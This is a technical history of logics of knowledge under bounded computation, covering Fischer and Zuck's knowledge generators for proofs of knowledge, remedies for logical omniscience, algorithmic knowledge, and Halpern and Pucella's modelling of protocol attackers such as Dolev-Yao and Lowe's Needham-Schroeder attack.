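Fischer and Zuck tested their logic on the square-root protocol. Let Q be the program that the prover runs, whether or not it follows the rules, and let ε be any number between 0 and 1. They show that the following formula is true whenever the verifier has accepted t rounds:

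B_v^(1−δ, M_V) K_p^(1−ε, M_Q) √y, where δ = 1/(2^t ε).

Here v is the verifier, p is the prover, B stands for belief, and √y is the function whose values are the square roots of y modulo N. M_V is a belief generator for the verifier, and M_Q is a knowledge generator for the prover. The formula means that the verifier believes with confidence 1 − δ that the prover can compute a root with probability at least 1 − ε.

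For 20 rounds, we might choose ε = 2^(−10), which is 1/1024. Then 2^t ε = 2^20 × 2^(−10) = 2^10, so δ is 1/1024 as well. The verifier believes with about 99.9% confidence that the prover can compute a root with probability at least about 99.9%.

With a smaller ε, the claim about the prover is stronger, but the verifier can be less confident of it. With ε = 2^(−15), δ rises to 1/32, so the confidence is only about 97%. If we require only that the prover succeed at least half the time, δ falls to 2^(−19), or about two in a million. More rounds allow both numbers to be smaller, and after 40 rounds ε and δ can both be below one in a million.

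The belief generator M_V returns "true" if the verifier accepted all t rounds, and "?" otherwise. M_Q is more complex. It starts by reading the prover's local state at the end of the protocol, which contains the prover's coin tosses and the challenges it received, since Fischer and Zuck assume that agents forget nothing.

1. Reconstruct the conversation. If the verifier rejected, return "?".
2. For each round i from 1 to t, run Q again from the beginning with the same coin tosses and the same challenges up to round i − 1. In round i, send the opposite challenge.
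3. If the new reply passes the verifier's test, divide one of the two replies for round i by the other and return the root.
4. If no round produces a root in this way, return "?".

Because the coin tosses are the same, the prover sends the same u in round i as before, and an honest prover's two replies give the root. If a cheating prover prepared u for only one of the challenges, M_Q does not get the root from that round and goes on to the next. For 20 rounds of the protocol, M_Q replays at most 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 rounds.

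M_Q is an extractor of the kind Tompa and Woll defined. It works from a record of the prover's run and may differ for each prover program. Fischer and Zuck use this extractor as a label on K_p in a logical formula, so "the prover knows a root" means that M_Q can extract a root from the prover's local state. They present their result as a way to express Tompa and Woll's condition in a logic of knowledge.

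The extractor that Bellare and Goldreich defined five years later has a harder task, because it must first find challenges that the prover can answer, whereas M_Q starts from a conversation that the verifier accepted. But M_Q has to run the prover's program itself, so it is efficient only if that program is. Fischer and Zuck therefore consider only efficient provers, while Bellare and Goldreich allow any prover.

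### Where the bound comes from

The argument for why δ is 1/(2^t ε) holds the prover's coin tosses fixed. As with the extractor for t rounds, a prover that can pass two different sequences of challenges can answer both challenges in the round where the sequences first differ, and M_Q then obtains a root. So M_Q can fail after an accepted conversation only if the prover could pass exactly one sequence. The verifier chooses that sequence with probability 2^(−t), so the probability that the verifier accepts and M_Q fails is at most 2^(−t).

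An accepted run is bad if M_Q has less than a 1 − ε chance of finding a root from the prover's local state. On a bad run, M_Q fails with probability greater than ε. If bad runs occur with probability b, bad runs on which M_Q fails occur with probability at least bε. The latter probability cannot exceed 2^(−t), so b is at most 1/(2^t ε), which is δ.

M_Q's success is uncertain only because a changed challenge may lead the prover to toss more coins than it did in the real run, and M_Q must toss those extra coins itself. If the prover never needs extra coins, M_Q either certainly succeeds or certainly fails, and the probability of a bad run is at most 2^(−t) whatever ε we choose.

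The verifier's confidence, 1 − δ, is an average over all runs with the same N, y and number of rounds. It includes rejected runs, in which M_V returns "?" and so cannot be wrong, so it is not the probability that a prover who has just passed knows a root. If a cheat knows no root and guesses all 20 challenges in advance, the verifier accepts less than once in a million runs, but every time it does, its belief is false. To calculate how likely an accepted prover is to be honest, we would need to know how often cheats turn up, and Fischer and Zuck make no assumption about that.

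They also had to allow for a verifier that does not know which program Q the prover runs. A second version of the theorem covers a family of systems, one for each efficient program the prover might run. The same M_V works in all of them, while each Q has its own M_Q. The verifier can therefore form its belief without knowing Q. It could not run M_Q, because it has neither the prover's program nor the prover's coin tosses.

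The second version also rules out trivial relative knowledge, in which a generator has the answer to one problem written into it, because for each Q a single M_Q must work for every y and N. M_Q can use a root written into the prover's program, but then the prover does have the root.

### An efficient test for knowledge

Yoram Moses made a simpler proposal, which Fischer and Zuck knew from an unpublished 1987 manuscript. He published it as *Resource-Bounded Knowledge* at a conference on reasoning about knowledge in March 1988, where Tompa also presented his digest on proofs of knowledge. As Fischer and Zuck describe it, Moses kept K_i φ but also required an efficient algorithm that decides, from i's local state alone, whether K_i φ is true. In their terms, the algorithm is a generator that always returns "true" or "false", never "?".

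Fischer and Zuck found this reasonable for protocols in which machines act on what they know. For example, A might follow the rule that it stops sending a message once it knows that B has it. At every moment A must either send or stop, so it needs a definite answer about whether it knows. If the test shows that A does not know, A can conclude that its information leaves open whether B has the message. A "?" from a knowledge generator would not justify this conclusion, because the generator might have failed to find an answer that A's information determines.

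The same requirement makes the definition too strict for secrets that an agent holds by luck. An agent's local state might contain a number k and a number N that is the product of two large primes. Sometimes the agent chose the primes and still has them, and sometimes it only received N. Let φ be the statement that N has a prime factor below k. Whether φ is true depends only on N and k, so K_i φ is true exactly when φ is. A test for K_i φ would have to determine whether N has a factor below k even when the agent doesn't have the primes. With such a test, we could find the smaller factor of a 1024-bit number in about 512 steps by repeatedly halving the range in which it might lie, so no such test exists if factoring is hard.

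Under Moses's definition, then, even the agent who chose the primes would not know whether the smaller one is below k, although it only has to look at two numbers in its own local state to find out. A knowledge generator can make this check. It returns "true" if the local state contains two primes whose product is N and one of them is below k, and "?" otherwise. The agent who chose the primes then knows φ relative to this generator whenever φ is true, while an agent who has only N does not.

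According to Fischer and Zuck, Moses recognised some of these limits and acknowledged that cryptography would require his framework to include probability and to cover functions as well as statements. Twenty-five years later, Pucella concluded that security research based on epistemic logic could not advance much without a deeper understanding of resource-bounded knowledge.

### What the verifier does not learn

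Fischer and Zuck had not found a way to express that a verifier learns nothing beyond what the prover set out to show. They warned that proving a protocol conveys no extra knowledge expressible in a chosen logic would not be enough, because the logic might be unable to express what the protocol gives away. For example, if a prover handed over the factors of N, a logic with only the implicit knowledge operator K_i could not express the change, since every agent implicitly knew the factors beforehand. To check that a logic is expressive enough, Fischer and Zuck suggested showing that any protocol that is zero knowledge according to the logic is also zero knowledge in the sense of Goldwasser and colleagues.

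Moses returned to the problem with Joseph Halpern and Mark Tuttle. Halpern had already outlined a form of probabilistic knowledge in a conference talk in August 1987 and claimed that it could be extended to a verifier's knowledge after an interactive proof. In May 1988, their paper *A Knowledge-Based Analysis of Zero Knowledge* (Halpern, Moses and Tuttle, 1988) defined interactive proofs using a notion they called practical knowledge.

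The simulator argument, which shows that a zero-knowledge proof cannot help a verifier factor N, also applies to knowledge of facts. If the verifier can establish a fact by running an efficient procedure on the real conversation, it could have learned almost as much alone by running the procedure on a simulated conversation. The argument does not cover the statement being proved, because the simulator has to work only when that statement is true.

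This argument concludes that the verifier gains nothing from a proof that is zero knowledge. To capture zero knowledge completely, a formula about what the verifier knows must also be false for every proof that is not zero knowledge. Every failure of simulation, however obscure, would then have to let the verifier know or compute something after the conversation that it could not before. Halpern, Pass and Raman (2009) present such a formula in *An epistemic characterization of zero knowledge* and report that the 1988 paper left open whether one existed.

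## Algorithmic knowledge and its forerunners, 1975 to 1994

Logicians had begun trying to remove logical omniscience from epistemic logic before cryptographers defined proofs of knowledge. Hintikka had advocated the possible-worlds analysis since 1962, but in *Impossible possible worlds vindicated* (1975) he agreed that people obviously do not know everything that follows from what they know, and that this seemed to be a grave objection to the whole approach. He and others proposed several remedies over the next decade or so. In 1994, Halpern, Moses and Vardi proposed the remedy that ties knowledge most directly to computation, which makes the agent's algorithm part of its local state.

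### Worlds that only look possible

Jago (2006), in *Hintikka and Cresswell on Logical Omniscience*, presents Hintikka's problem as four claims that cannot all be true:

1. An agent knows φ exactly when φ is true in every world the agent considers possible.
2. Some agents know a fact without knowing everything that follows from it.
3. A sentence is a logical truth exactly when it is true in every logically possible world.
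4. Every world that an agent considers possible is logically possible.

Hintikka gave up the last claim. He argued that people follow the consequences of what they know only so far, so they have to reckon with "options which only look possible but which contain hidden contradictions". For example, someone who has not worked out whether 113 is prime considers some worlds possible in which it is prime and others in which it is not. Worlds in which 113 is not prime could not exist, but the person cannot see that, and so does not know that 113 is prime.

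Veikko Rantala's urn model describes impossible worlds. Evaluating a sentence in this model means drawing individuals from an urn, once for each "every" or "some" in the sentence. In an ordinary world the urn contains the same individuals at every draw, but in an impossible world some of them are missing at certain draws.

In an example adapted from Jago, a world contains only Ann and Bob. Ann knows herself and Bob, while Bob knows only himself. "Someone knows everyone" takes two draws and is true because Ann does. "Everyone knows someone who knows everyone" takes three draws and is false, because Bob knows only himself and he does not know Ann. If Ann is missing from the urn at the third draw, the last "everyone" covers only Bob, whom both of them know, so the sentence becomes true even though Bob still does not know Ann. Sentences that take at most two draws keep their truth values, so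 an agent who can think only two draws ahead cannot tell this impossible world from the ordinary one.

Jago objects that a sentence without "every" or "some" requires no draws, so the agent still knows every truth of propositional logic, however complicated. He also objects that the number of draws is a poor measure of an agent's ability. A mathematician who proves a theorem that takes ten draws must be able to think ten draws ahead. The model then implies that she knows every consequence of her knowledge that takes nine draws, including those unrelated to her theorem.

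Halpern and Pucella (2007), in *Dealing With Logical Omniscience*, describe a more general version, which they credit to a 1982 paper by Rantala. An impossible world is now any set of formulas that count as true there, so it can contain both p and ¬p, or neither. This removes every form of logical omniscience, but whoever builds the model has to decide which impossible worlds to include. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impossible Worlds* (2009) describes Jago's own later proposal, which admits only impossibilities that are not obvious. Some agents may consider it possible that Fermat's Last Theorem is false, but none should think the same of 0 = 1. The proposal depends partly on proofs, and it is unclear whether a proof's length is a good guide to how obvious its conclusion is.

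### Beliefs a machine can derive

Artificial intelligence researchers wanted to describe the beliefs of programs. In *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, Levesque (1984) looked for a logic that would also be more practical to compute with. His logic evaluates explicit beliefs in situations where a statement may be true, false, both or neither. Suppose a knowledge base is told that Ann is in London or Paris, and that she is not in London. It does not explicitly believe that she is in Paris, although most people would conclude this. The reason is that both facts hold in any situation where "Ann is in London" is both true and false, even if "Ann is in Paris" is not true there. The knowledge base does explicitly believe that she is in London, Paris or Rome, since this is true wherever the first fact is.

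The knowledge base can answer quickly, but it misses some easy conclusions. Suppose that the stored facts and the query both consist of clauses joined by "and", where each clause joins simple statements or their negations by "or". A program can then check in polynomial time whether each clause in the query contains a stored clause, as "London, Paris or Rome" contains "London or Paris". Levesque proved that every conclusion his logic allows also follows in ordinary logic, so the answers are correct.

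In *A Deduction Model of Belief and Its Logics*, Konolige (1984) gave each agent an initial set of beliefs and a process that derives some, but not necessarily all, of their consequences. For example, an agent might have only one rule, which lets it infer q from p and p ⇒ q. If it starts with "it is raining" and "if it is raining, the match is off", it comes to believe that the match is off. If it starts with the same conditional and "the match is not off", it does not come to believe that it is not raining, because it has no rule for inferring not-p from p ⇒ q and not-q.

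Konolige's *Belief and Incompleteness* opens with two imaginary chess programs about to play. Both know the rules, and the rules determine whether White can force a win, so the programs conclude that they must both know whether White can and that there is no reason to play. Their mistake is to assume that an agent believes all the consequences of its beliefs. Under the deduction model, each program would instead consider which conclusions the other's reasoning process can reach. The answer depends on how the model limits that process. If an agent believes everything its rules would eventually yield, it may believe things that would take longer than the age of the universe to derive.

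### Awareness

In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1985) proposed that an agent must be aware of a concept before it can have beliefs about it. Their model adds to each world a list of the formulas the agent is aware of. The agent explicitly knows φ if it implicitly knows φ and φ is on the list. The host of the ball implicitly knows both that 113 guests came and that 113 is prime. If the host's list contains "113 guests came" but not "113 is prime", the host explicitly knows only the first.

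In the same paper, they offered a separate logic of local reasoning, in which an agent resembles a society of minds. Each mind has its own cluster of beliefs, and the clusters may contradict each other. Such an agent can believe p in one cluster and p ⇒ q in another without ever combining them to infer q. The full version of the paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that logical omniscience has several sources, which is a good reason to have more than one remedy.

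Halpern and Pucella restate a known result that awareness, impossible worlds and knowledge algorithms are, in one sense, equally expressive. For any finite set F of formulas, even a contradictory one, each approach has a model in which the agent knows exactly the formulas in F. With impossible worlds, the agent considers only one world possible, and exactly the formulas in F are true there. With awareness, we put F on the agent's list and let the agent consider no worlds possible. Every formula is then true in all the worlds the agent considers possible, because there are none, so the list alone determines what the agent knows. With a knowledge algorithm, we write F into the program.

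The equivalence no longer holds when the agent must consider at least one genuinely possible world, since an agent in an awareness model then cannot know both p and ¬p. It also fails when the model includes probabilities. An agent in an awareness model must give logically equivalent statements the same probability, whereas an agent in a model with impossible worlds can give them different probabilities if it has not noticed that they are equivalent.

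The result also shows that although we can always list what an agent knows, the list doesn't explain why the agent knows one fact and not another. If the agent calculates its answers, we can explain this by describing the calculation.

### Putting the algorithm in the local state

In their 1994 paper, Halpern and colleagues wanted a notion of knowledge for agents that must compute what they know in order to act on it. They regarded Moses's resource-bounded knowledge and his 1988 paper with Halpern and Tuttle as precursors. Fischer and Zuck had defined relative knowledge by attaching a program to the knowledge operator, whereas in the 1994 paper the program belongs to the agent.

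The paper first considers what it means for an agent to have an algorithm for determining whether it knows φ. Part of having such an algorithm is knowing when to use it, so it is not enough that some algorithm gives the right answer. Suppose an agent can run two programs, one that always returns "Yes" and one that always returns "No". At any given point, K_i φ is either true or false, so one of the programs is right, but the agent still has no answer because it cannot tell which one.

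To deal with this, Halpern and colleagues define agent i's local state as a pair (A, ℓ), where A is the knowledge algorithm i currently uses and ℓ is its local data, the rest of i's information. Given a formula φ and the data ℓ, A must stop and return one of three answers. "Yes" means that i knows φ, "No" means that i does not know φ, and "?" means that i cannot compute whether it knows φ. "No" does not mean that φ is false. If we ask the person in San Francisco whether they know that London is sunny, "No" is correct whatever the weather in London.

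The definition of algorithmic knowledge is then short:

X_i φ is true at (r, m) exactly when A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", where r_i(m) = (A, ℓ).

Both "No" and "?" make X_i φ false. As Halpern and Pucella note in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, the logic therefore cannot distinguish an agent that finds it does not know φ from one that gives up.

For example, suppose agent i sees a number on a display and stores it in its data. Let D_k be the statement that the number has a prime factor below k. When asked about D_k, i's algorithm tries the primes below k one by one, but never any above 1,000.

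- If one of them divides the number, it returns "Yes".
- If none does and k is at most 1,000, it returns "No".
- If none does and k is greater than 1,000, it returns "?".
- If asked about any other formula, it returns "?".

When the display shows 77, the algorithm returns "Yes" for D_10, because 7 divides 77, and "No" for D_5, because 2 and 3 do not. If the display shows the product of two secret 512-bit primes, agent i implicitly knows D_k for k = 2^512, because both primes are below 2^512, but the algorithm returns "?". The algorithm also returns "?" for all formulas not of the form D_k, so the agent explicitly knows no logical truths except those of that form and is therefore not logically omniscient.

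The agent's algorithm can differ from point to point, since the agent may choose among several or use new information to devise another. The pair (A, ℓ) therefore does not completely solve the puzzle of the two trivial programs. We could build a model in which i's state contains the "Yes" program whenever the displayed number has a prime factor below some fixed k, and the "No" program whenever it does not. Agent i would then always answer correctly about D_k without doing any arithmetic. The choice of program would be a stored answer, and the definition does not require us to explain how it got into i's state. Relative knowledge has a similar loophole, since a knowledge generator can have the factors of one particular number written into it.

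### Soundness and completeness

Whether the answers are right is a separate matter. A knowledge algorithm A is sound for agent i in a system if two conditions hold for every formula φ, at every point where i uses A:

- If A(φ, ℓ) = "Yes", then K_i φ is true.
- If A(φ, ℓ) = "No", then K_i φ is false.

It is complete if it never returns "?" at any of these points.

The algorithm for D_k is sound. Since i's data record the displayed number, the number and its factors are the same at every point compatible with i's local state. If the algorithm finds a factor below k, then D_k is true at all these points, so K_i D_k is true. If it tries every prime below k and finds no factor, then D_k is false at all these points, so K_i D_k is false. An answer of "?" cannot violate soundness, so an algorithm that always returns "?" is sound, although it is useless.

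The two trivial programs are not sound. The program that always returns "Yes" returns it even for a contradiction, which no agent implicitly knows, and the program that always returns "No" returns it even for a logical truth, which every agent implicitly knows.

Few applications need an algorithm that is complete for all formulas, so Halpern and colleagues define completeness with respect to a set of formulas and a set of possible local data. The algorithm above is complete for the statements D_k with k up to 1,000, whatever number the display shows. A program that acts on knowledge contains only finitely many tests, such as whether B has received the message, and the agent needs definite answers only to those tests and only in the states where the program runs them. Halpern and colleagues associate soundness with rationality, since a rational agent does not want to act on incorrect information,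 and completeness with expertise, since an expert returns "?" less often.

If A is sound, algorithmic knowledge implies implicit knowledge wherever i uses A. That is, X_i φ ⇒ K_i φ is true there, by the first condition for soundness. Since whatever an agent implicitly knows is true, X_i φ ⇒ φ is true there as well.

If A is also complete, X_i φ and K_i φ are equivalent. When K_i φ is true, soundness rules out the answer "No" and completeness rules out "?", so A must return "Yes". An agent with such an algorithm is again logically omniscient. Moses's 1988 definition required a definite answer about each fact, whereas a knowledge algorithm, like Fischer and Zuck's generators, may return "?".

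An agent always implicitly knows whether it has algorithmic knowledge of φ, even if its algorithm is unsound:

X_i φ ⇒ K_i X_i φ and ¬X_i φ ⇒ K_i ¬X_i φ.

A's answer depends only on φ, A and ℓ. A and ℓ are the same at every point compatible with i's local state, so A returns the same answer at all these points, and X_i φ is either true at all of them or false at all of them. But the agent may be unable to report whether X_i φ is true. The algorithm for D_k returns "Yes" when asked about D_10 and the number 77, but "?" when asked about X_i D_10, because it returns "?" for any formula that is not of the form D_k.

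Finally, algorithmic knowledge gives us a version of awareness. Say that i is aware of φ, written Aw_i φ, if A returns "Yes" or "No" when asked about φ. For a sound algorithm,

X_i φ ⇔ (K_i φ ∧ Aw_i φ).

If A returns "Yes", then i is aware of φ by definition and implicitly knows φ by soundness. Conversely, suppose that i is aware of φ and implicitly knows it. Then A returns a definite answer, and soundness rules out "No", so the answer is "Yes". Fagin and Halpern define explicit knowledge as this combination of awareness and implicit knowledge, but here the algorithm determines which formulas the agent is aware of.

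The word "awareness" fits poorly here, because the agent with the 1024-bit number counts as unaware of D_k for k = 2^512 even if it understands the question but cannot answer it.

Computing what one knows can be easier than deciding whether a formula is a logical truth. In the S5 logic of several agents, the latter problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. But to find out whether it knows φ, an agent only has to check whether K_i φ is true in its present state. This is a model-checking problem, and it may be easy, as it is for D_10 and the number 77.

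### The earlier models as special cases

To express Konolige's deduction model in this framework, we put the agent's initial beliefs in ℓ and its rules in the algorithm A, which returns "Yes" if it can derive φ from the beliefs using the rules. This works if the set of initial beliefs is finite and some procedure can always determine whether a derivation exists. Konolige also allowed rules for which no such procedure exists. Halpern and colleagues require A to stop, which excludes these rules, but they could include them by dropping that requirement.

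Another model from this period, the step-logic of Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis, describes reasoning that takes place over time. Here ℓ contains the formulas the agent has deduced so far, and each step adds whatever the agent deduces next. The knowledge algorithm only has to check whether ℓ contains φ.

The algorithm for Levesque's logic uses κ, the conjunction of all the facts that a knowledge base has received. When asked about φ, it returns "Yes" if explicit belief in κ implies explicit belief in φ, and "?" otherwise. For formulas made of clauses, the algorithm is sound and runs in polynomial time. It is not complete; for example, it returns "?" when asked whether Ann is in Paris.

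Halpern and Pucella show how a knowledge algorithm can include awareness. Given one program that determines whether the agent is aware of φ and another that determines whether φ is true in every world the agent considers possible, the algorithm runs the first and, if the agent is aware of φ, runs the second. They also show how to turn any knowledge algorithm into an impossible world, in which the true formulas are exactly those for which the algorithm returns "Yes". An algorithm that returns "Yes" for both φ and ¬φ is unsound and produces a contradictory world, but it may still accurately describe how a limited agent works.

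Such a translation preserves the set of formulas the agent knows, but it can lose the reason the agent knows them. Someone who has not worked out whether a large number n is prime may not be using any particular algorithm. Halpern and Pucella think this person's state of mind is easier to describe with two worlds, one where n is prime and one where it is not. With an algorithm, we would have to interpret "knows that n is prime" as "has established by a particular test that n is prime". They suggest starting with a world for every combination of answers and removing the worlds that some simple test can rule out. For three numbers, there are eight combinations, only one of which is really possible. As the person spends more time calculating, the test becomes stronger and fewer worlds remain.

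That describes a puzzled person better, but the test that removes worlds is itself an algorithm. For a machine whose program we have, I see little reason to describe the worlds instead of the program.

### Blackjack and encryption

Separating the algorithm A from the data ℓ lets us distinguish two ways one agent can be better off than another, by having better data or a better algorithm. Halpern and colleagues associate the data with "knowing that" and the algorithm with "knowing how". In blackjack, players decide whether to draw another card, aiming for a total as close to 21 as possible without exceeding it. A naive player's data often contain only the player's own hand and the cards now face up on the table, and the algorithm is a simple rule. A card counter also remembers cards from earlier rounds and has a better algorithm for using them. The odds are against the naive player but favour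 a sufficiently skilled counter.

Suppose the dealer is using a single deck and all four aces have appeared since the last shuffle, so the next card cannot be an ace. A player who has forgotten the earlier rounds does not know this even implicitly, because the player's data are compatible with an ace. A player who has written down every card knows it implicitly, but not explicitly if the player's algorithm ignores the notes. A counter who checks the notes knows it explicitly. The operator K_i distinguishes the forgetful player from the note-taker, but we need X_i to distinguish the note-taker from the counter. Financial traders likewise differ in the information they have and in how they interpret it.

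In the paper's example about encryption, agent i has a secret key and agent j does not. We can illustrate this with a tiny version of the public-key system RSA, in which i publishes the number 77 and the exponent 7. To encrypt the message 2, a sender raises it to the seventh power modulo 77, which gives 128 − 77 = 51. Since i knows that 77 is 7 × 11, i can work out that raising a number to the 43rd power modulo 77 reverses the encryption, and so recover 2 from 51. With numbers of realistic size, j has no known efficient way to recover the message.

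Suppose that i receives 51 and j intercepts it. Let φ be the statement that the message is 2. No other message encrypts to 51, so φ is true at every point compatible with either agent's local state, and both K_i φ and K_j φ are true. Given φ, i's algorithm decrypts 51, compares the result with 2 and returns "Yes", so X_i φ is true. If j's algorithm has no way to obtain the message, it returns "?", so X_j φ is false. With X, the logic can express that the encryption keeps j from computing the message.

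In the example, however, the encryption function is public, so j can encrypt 2, see that the result is 51, and conclude that the message is 2. If j's algorithm does this, X_j φ is true, however large the numbers are. Yet j might never have found the message if nobody had suggested 2. X_j applies to statements, so it does not distinguish confirming a guess from finding a value. Fischer and Zuck's knowledge of values does distinguish them, because a generator for the message has to produce it. Cryptographers prevent such tests by mixing fresh random numbers into each encryption, so that encrypting 2 again gives a different result. An efficient algorithm for j can then do little better than return "?".

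Halpern and colleagues also use the example to discuss what i knows about j. Agent i may be sure that j has intercepted 51 and lacks the key, but unsure whether j has an algorithm that breaks the code. To represent this, the system can include points that i cannot tell apart, where j has the same data but different algorithms. Agent i then implicitly knows that j cannot read the message only if j's algorithm fails at all of these points.

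Halpern and Pucella think that this works well when there are only a few algorithms that j might have. Someone who doesn't know how an eavesdropper might break the code, and cares only whether the code has been broken, can use awareness instead. The model would contain some worlds where the eavesdropper is aware of the message and some where they aren't, with a probability for each group.

### What the modeller has to decide

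It is not always obvious what belongs to the algorithm and what to the data. In the encryption example, we could store the factors 7 and 11 in i's data. Agents i and j might then have the same algorithm, which decrypts messages if it finds a key, and differ only in their data. Or we could write the exponent 43 into i's decryption program, so that the agents differ in their algorithms. Halpern and colleagues leave this choice to the modeller, saying it depends on the application.

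For a single local state, the choice need not affect what i knows, since K_i and X_i both depend on the whole state, but it can affect which algorithms are sound. If every agent uses the same decryption algorithm and keeps the key in its data, one faulty key can produce a wrong "Yes" and make the algorithm unsound for the agent that holds it, even at points where that agent has the correct key. If each key is part of a different program, only the program with the faulty key is unsound.

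Without constraints on A, algorithmic knowledge obeys no interesting laws of its own. An algorithm might return "Yes" for "φ and ψ" but "?" for φ, because the framework represents every possible kind of reasoner, including very bad ones. Halpern and Pucella prove that, for a single agent, the only valid formulas are those that propositional logic already makes valid if we treat each statement of the form "the agent knows φ" as a simple statement with no internal structure.

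Later researchers obtained more laws by restricting the algorithms. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge* (2006), Pucella studied agents whose algorithms search for derivations from a given set of rules. Kaplan and Schubert (2000) did not specify the agent's reasoning mechanism but required it to satisfy constraints. These constraints guarantee that one agent can reason correctly about another's beliefs by using its own mechanism to simulate the other's.

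Unless A is sound, X_i φ expresses only belief, since A can return "Yes" when φ is false. Halpern and colleagues find this reasonable because agents make mistakes, and a knowledge base may revise a wrong answer when it receives new information. But an agent cannot always tell which of its beliefs are knowledge, because soundness depends on every point where the agent uses A, and the agent may have no way to check them all. A single wrong "Yes" or "No" anywhere in the system makes A unsound, so algorithms that toss coins and occasionally err need a different standard.

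The framework also treats every computation as if it fitted into a single round, the step from time m to m + 1 in a run, however many instructions the algorithm A executes. Halpern and colleagues explain that a round and an algorithm's running time are different notions of time. A round is a convenient unit of activity, perhaps long enough for each process to send a message to all the others, while running time is the number of instructions executed. A modeller might allow a polynomial number of instructions per round and spread longer computations over several successive states.

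The definition of X_i does not require this, however. If A tries possible divisors until it finds one, the agent explicitly knows the factors of a 1024-bit number in the same round it first sees the number, even though A may perform as many as 10^154 divisions. Fischer and Zuck required knowledge generators to be efficient, but in algorithmic knowledge the modeller has to impose that limit when choosing A.

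## Attackers with limited computing power and algorithms that err, 2002 to 2012

Algorithmic knowledge lets the modeller choose the algorithm. This is useful in security, where we want to know what an attacker can work out. Halpern and Pucella's *Modeling Adversaries in a Logic for Security Protocol Analysis*, first presented in 2002, treats the attacker as one more agent and describes its abilities with a knowledge algorithm. Pucella's doctoral thesis under Halpern, *Reasoning about Resource-Bounded Knowledge* (2004), combines this work with two extensions, one for algorithms that apply inference rules and one for algorithms that toss coins and sometimes err.

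### An attacker as an algorithm

One of their examples is a protocol that two people use to confirm each other's identity. Each has a public key for encryption and a secret key for decryption.

1. Alice picks a fresh random number a and sends Bob a and her name, encrypted with Bob's public key.
2. Bob picks a fresh random number b and sends Alice a, b and his name, encrypted with Alice's public key.
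3. Alice sends back b, encrypted with Bob's public key.

Alice concludes that she is talking to Bob, because only Bob could have read a. Bob reasons the same way about b. Both conclusions depend on the two numbers staying secret.

Suppose Eve intercepts every message. Let has(a) be the statement that some message Eve has received contains a, whether or not she can decrypt it. Its truth depends only on the messages in Eve's local state, so Eve implicitly knows has(a) as soon as she intercepts Alice's first message. Halpern and Pucella therefore require only that Eve lack algorithmic knowledge of has(a) for a to count as secret, meaning that her algorithm must not return "Yes" when asked about has(a).

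Most work on protocols assumes the attacker that Danny Dolev and Andrew Yao described in 1983. This attacker can take messages apart, decrypt them with keys it holds, and build and send new ones, but it cannot otherwise break the encryption. The knowledge algorithm for has(a) that models this attacker works as follows.

1. List the keys that Eve held at the start.
2. Split every intercepted message into its parts and decrypt any part that a listed key opens. Add any keys that turn up to the list, and repeat until no new ones appear.
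3. Return "Yes" if a is among the resulting pieces.

If a is not among them, the algorithm in *Modeling Adversaries* returns "No". This answer is wrong by the 1994 definition of soundness, because Eve implicitly knows has(a). The version in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge* returns "?" instead, which removes the error without changing what Eve explicitly knows.

Other logics build the attacker's limits into the meaning of "knows". Martín Abadi and Mark Tuttle (1991) replaced every message that an agent cannot decrypt with the same blank symbol, and treated two states as indistinguishable if they look alike after the replacement. Eve then does not know that she has the number a, because the blank might stand for a message containing a different number. But Halpern and Pucella point out that in this logic she can still perform any computation on what she can read, so if Alice sent a 1024-bit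 number unencrypted, Eve would know its factors.

An attacker can also send messages. In Halpern and Pucella's model, Eve can send only what she can build by joining and encrypting pieces for which her algorithm returns "Yes". Her explicit knowledge therefore limits her actions, but an attack may need very little of it. The original version of the protocol above, which Roger Needham and Michael Schroeder published in 1978, left Bob's name out of step 2. Analysts had assumed that the attacker was an outsider, but in 1995 Gavin Lowe considered one with whom Alice is willing to talk. Alice starts a session with Eve, who decrypts a and encrypts it again for Bob to start a session with him in Alice's name. Eve cannot read Bob's reply, but she forwards it to Alice, who takes b for Eve's number and returns it encrypted with Eve's key. Eve now has b and can convince Bob that she is Alice, without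 having broken any encryption. If step 2 had included Bob's name, Alice would have noticed that the reply did not come from Eve.

### Duck-Duck-Goose and guessed passwords

A Dolev-Yao attacker misses anything that follows from the way a protocol works. Halpern and Pucella's extreme example is the Duck-Duck-Goose protocol, in which an agent sends the bits of its secret key one at a time. Suppose the key is 1011 and Eve has intercepted 1, 0, 1 and 1. Because the agent always follows the protocol, the key is 1011 in every run compatible with these messages, so Eve implicitly knows the key. The Dolev-Yao algorithm does not find the key, because it looks for it inside a message and each message contains a single bit.

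The gap between implicit and explicit knowledge arises here because the Dolev-Yao algorithm has no instruction to treat the four bits as a key, not because joining them is hard. To model an Eve who understands the protocol, Halpern and Pucella write another algorithm that returns "Yes" once the recorded bits form the key. They combine the two by running the Dolev-Yao algorithm first, then the new one if the first does not return "Yes".

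They also model an attacker who guesses, following a 2002 proposal by Lowe. Suppose a server sends Alice a random number, and she proves her identity by returning it encrypted with her password. Eve overhears both messages. She can guess a password, encrypt the number with it and compare the result with Alice's reply, without contacting anyone. More generally, Eve can confirm a guess if she can use it to derive a value she can also obtain another way. When asked about a password, the algorithm for this attacker returns "Yes" if the intercepted messages would confirm that guess.

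This algorithm has the same weakness as the earlier example in which an eavesdropper encrypts 2 to check whether the message is 2. It returns "Yes" for Alice's actual password however many passwords she could have chosen. That warning is sensible if she chose a dictionary word, because Eve can try every word in the dictionary. It greatly overstates the risk for a long random key, which Eve could never find, even though she could check it if she had it. The formal definition of has(m) also has to be extended to cover this case, because no message contains the password Alice used to encrypt it. The same is true of the key in Duck-Duck-Goose.

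A further version, in *Probabilistic Algorithmic Knowledge*, lets Eve guess by adding r randomly chosen keys to her list before she starts decrypting. If the intercepted messages use K different keys out of T possible ones, a guess misses all of them with probability 1 − K/T, and r guesses all miss with probability (1 − K/T)^r. Halpern and Pucella deduce that guessing helps with probability below 1 − e^(−2rK/T), as long as K is less than half of T. For ten keys and a billion guesses, this bound is less than three in ten million if the keys are 56 bits long and nearly 2% if they are 40 bits long.

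### Inference rules as the algorithm

The Dolev-Yao algorithm searches for derivations from a few fixed rules. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella studies all algorithms of this kind. The rules for a Dolev-Yao attacker are:

- An agent that receives a message has it.
- An agent that has an encrypted message and the key that opens it has the contents.
- An agent that has two messages joined together has each of them.

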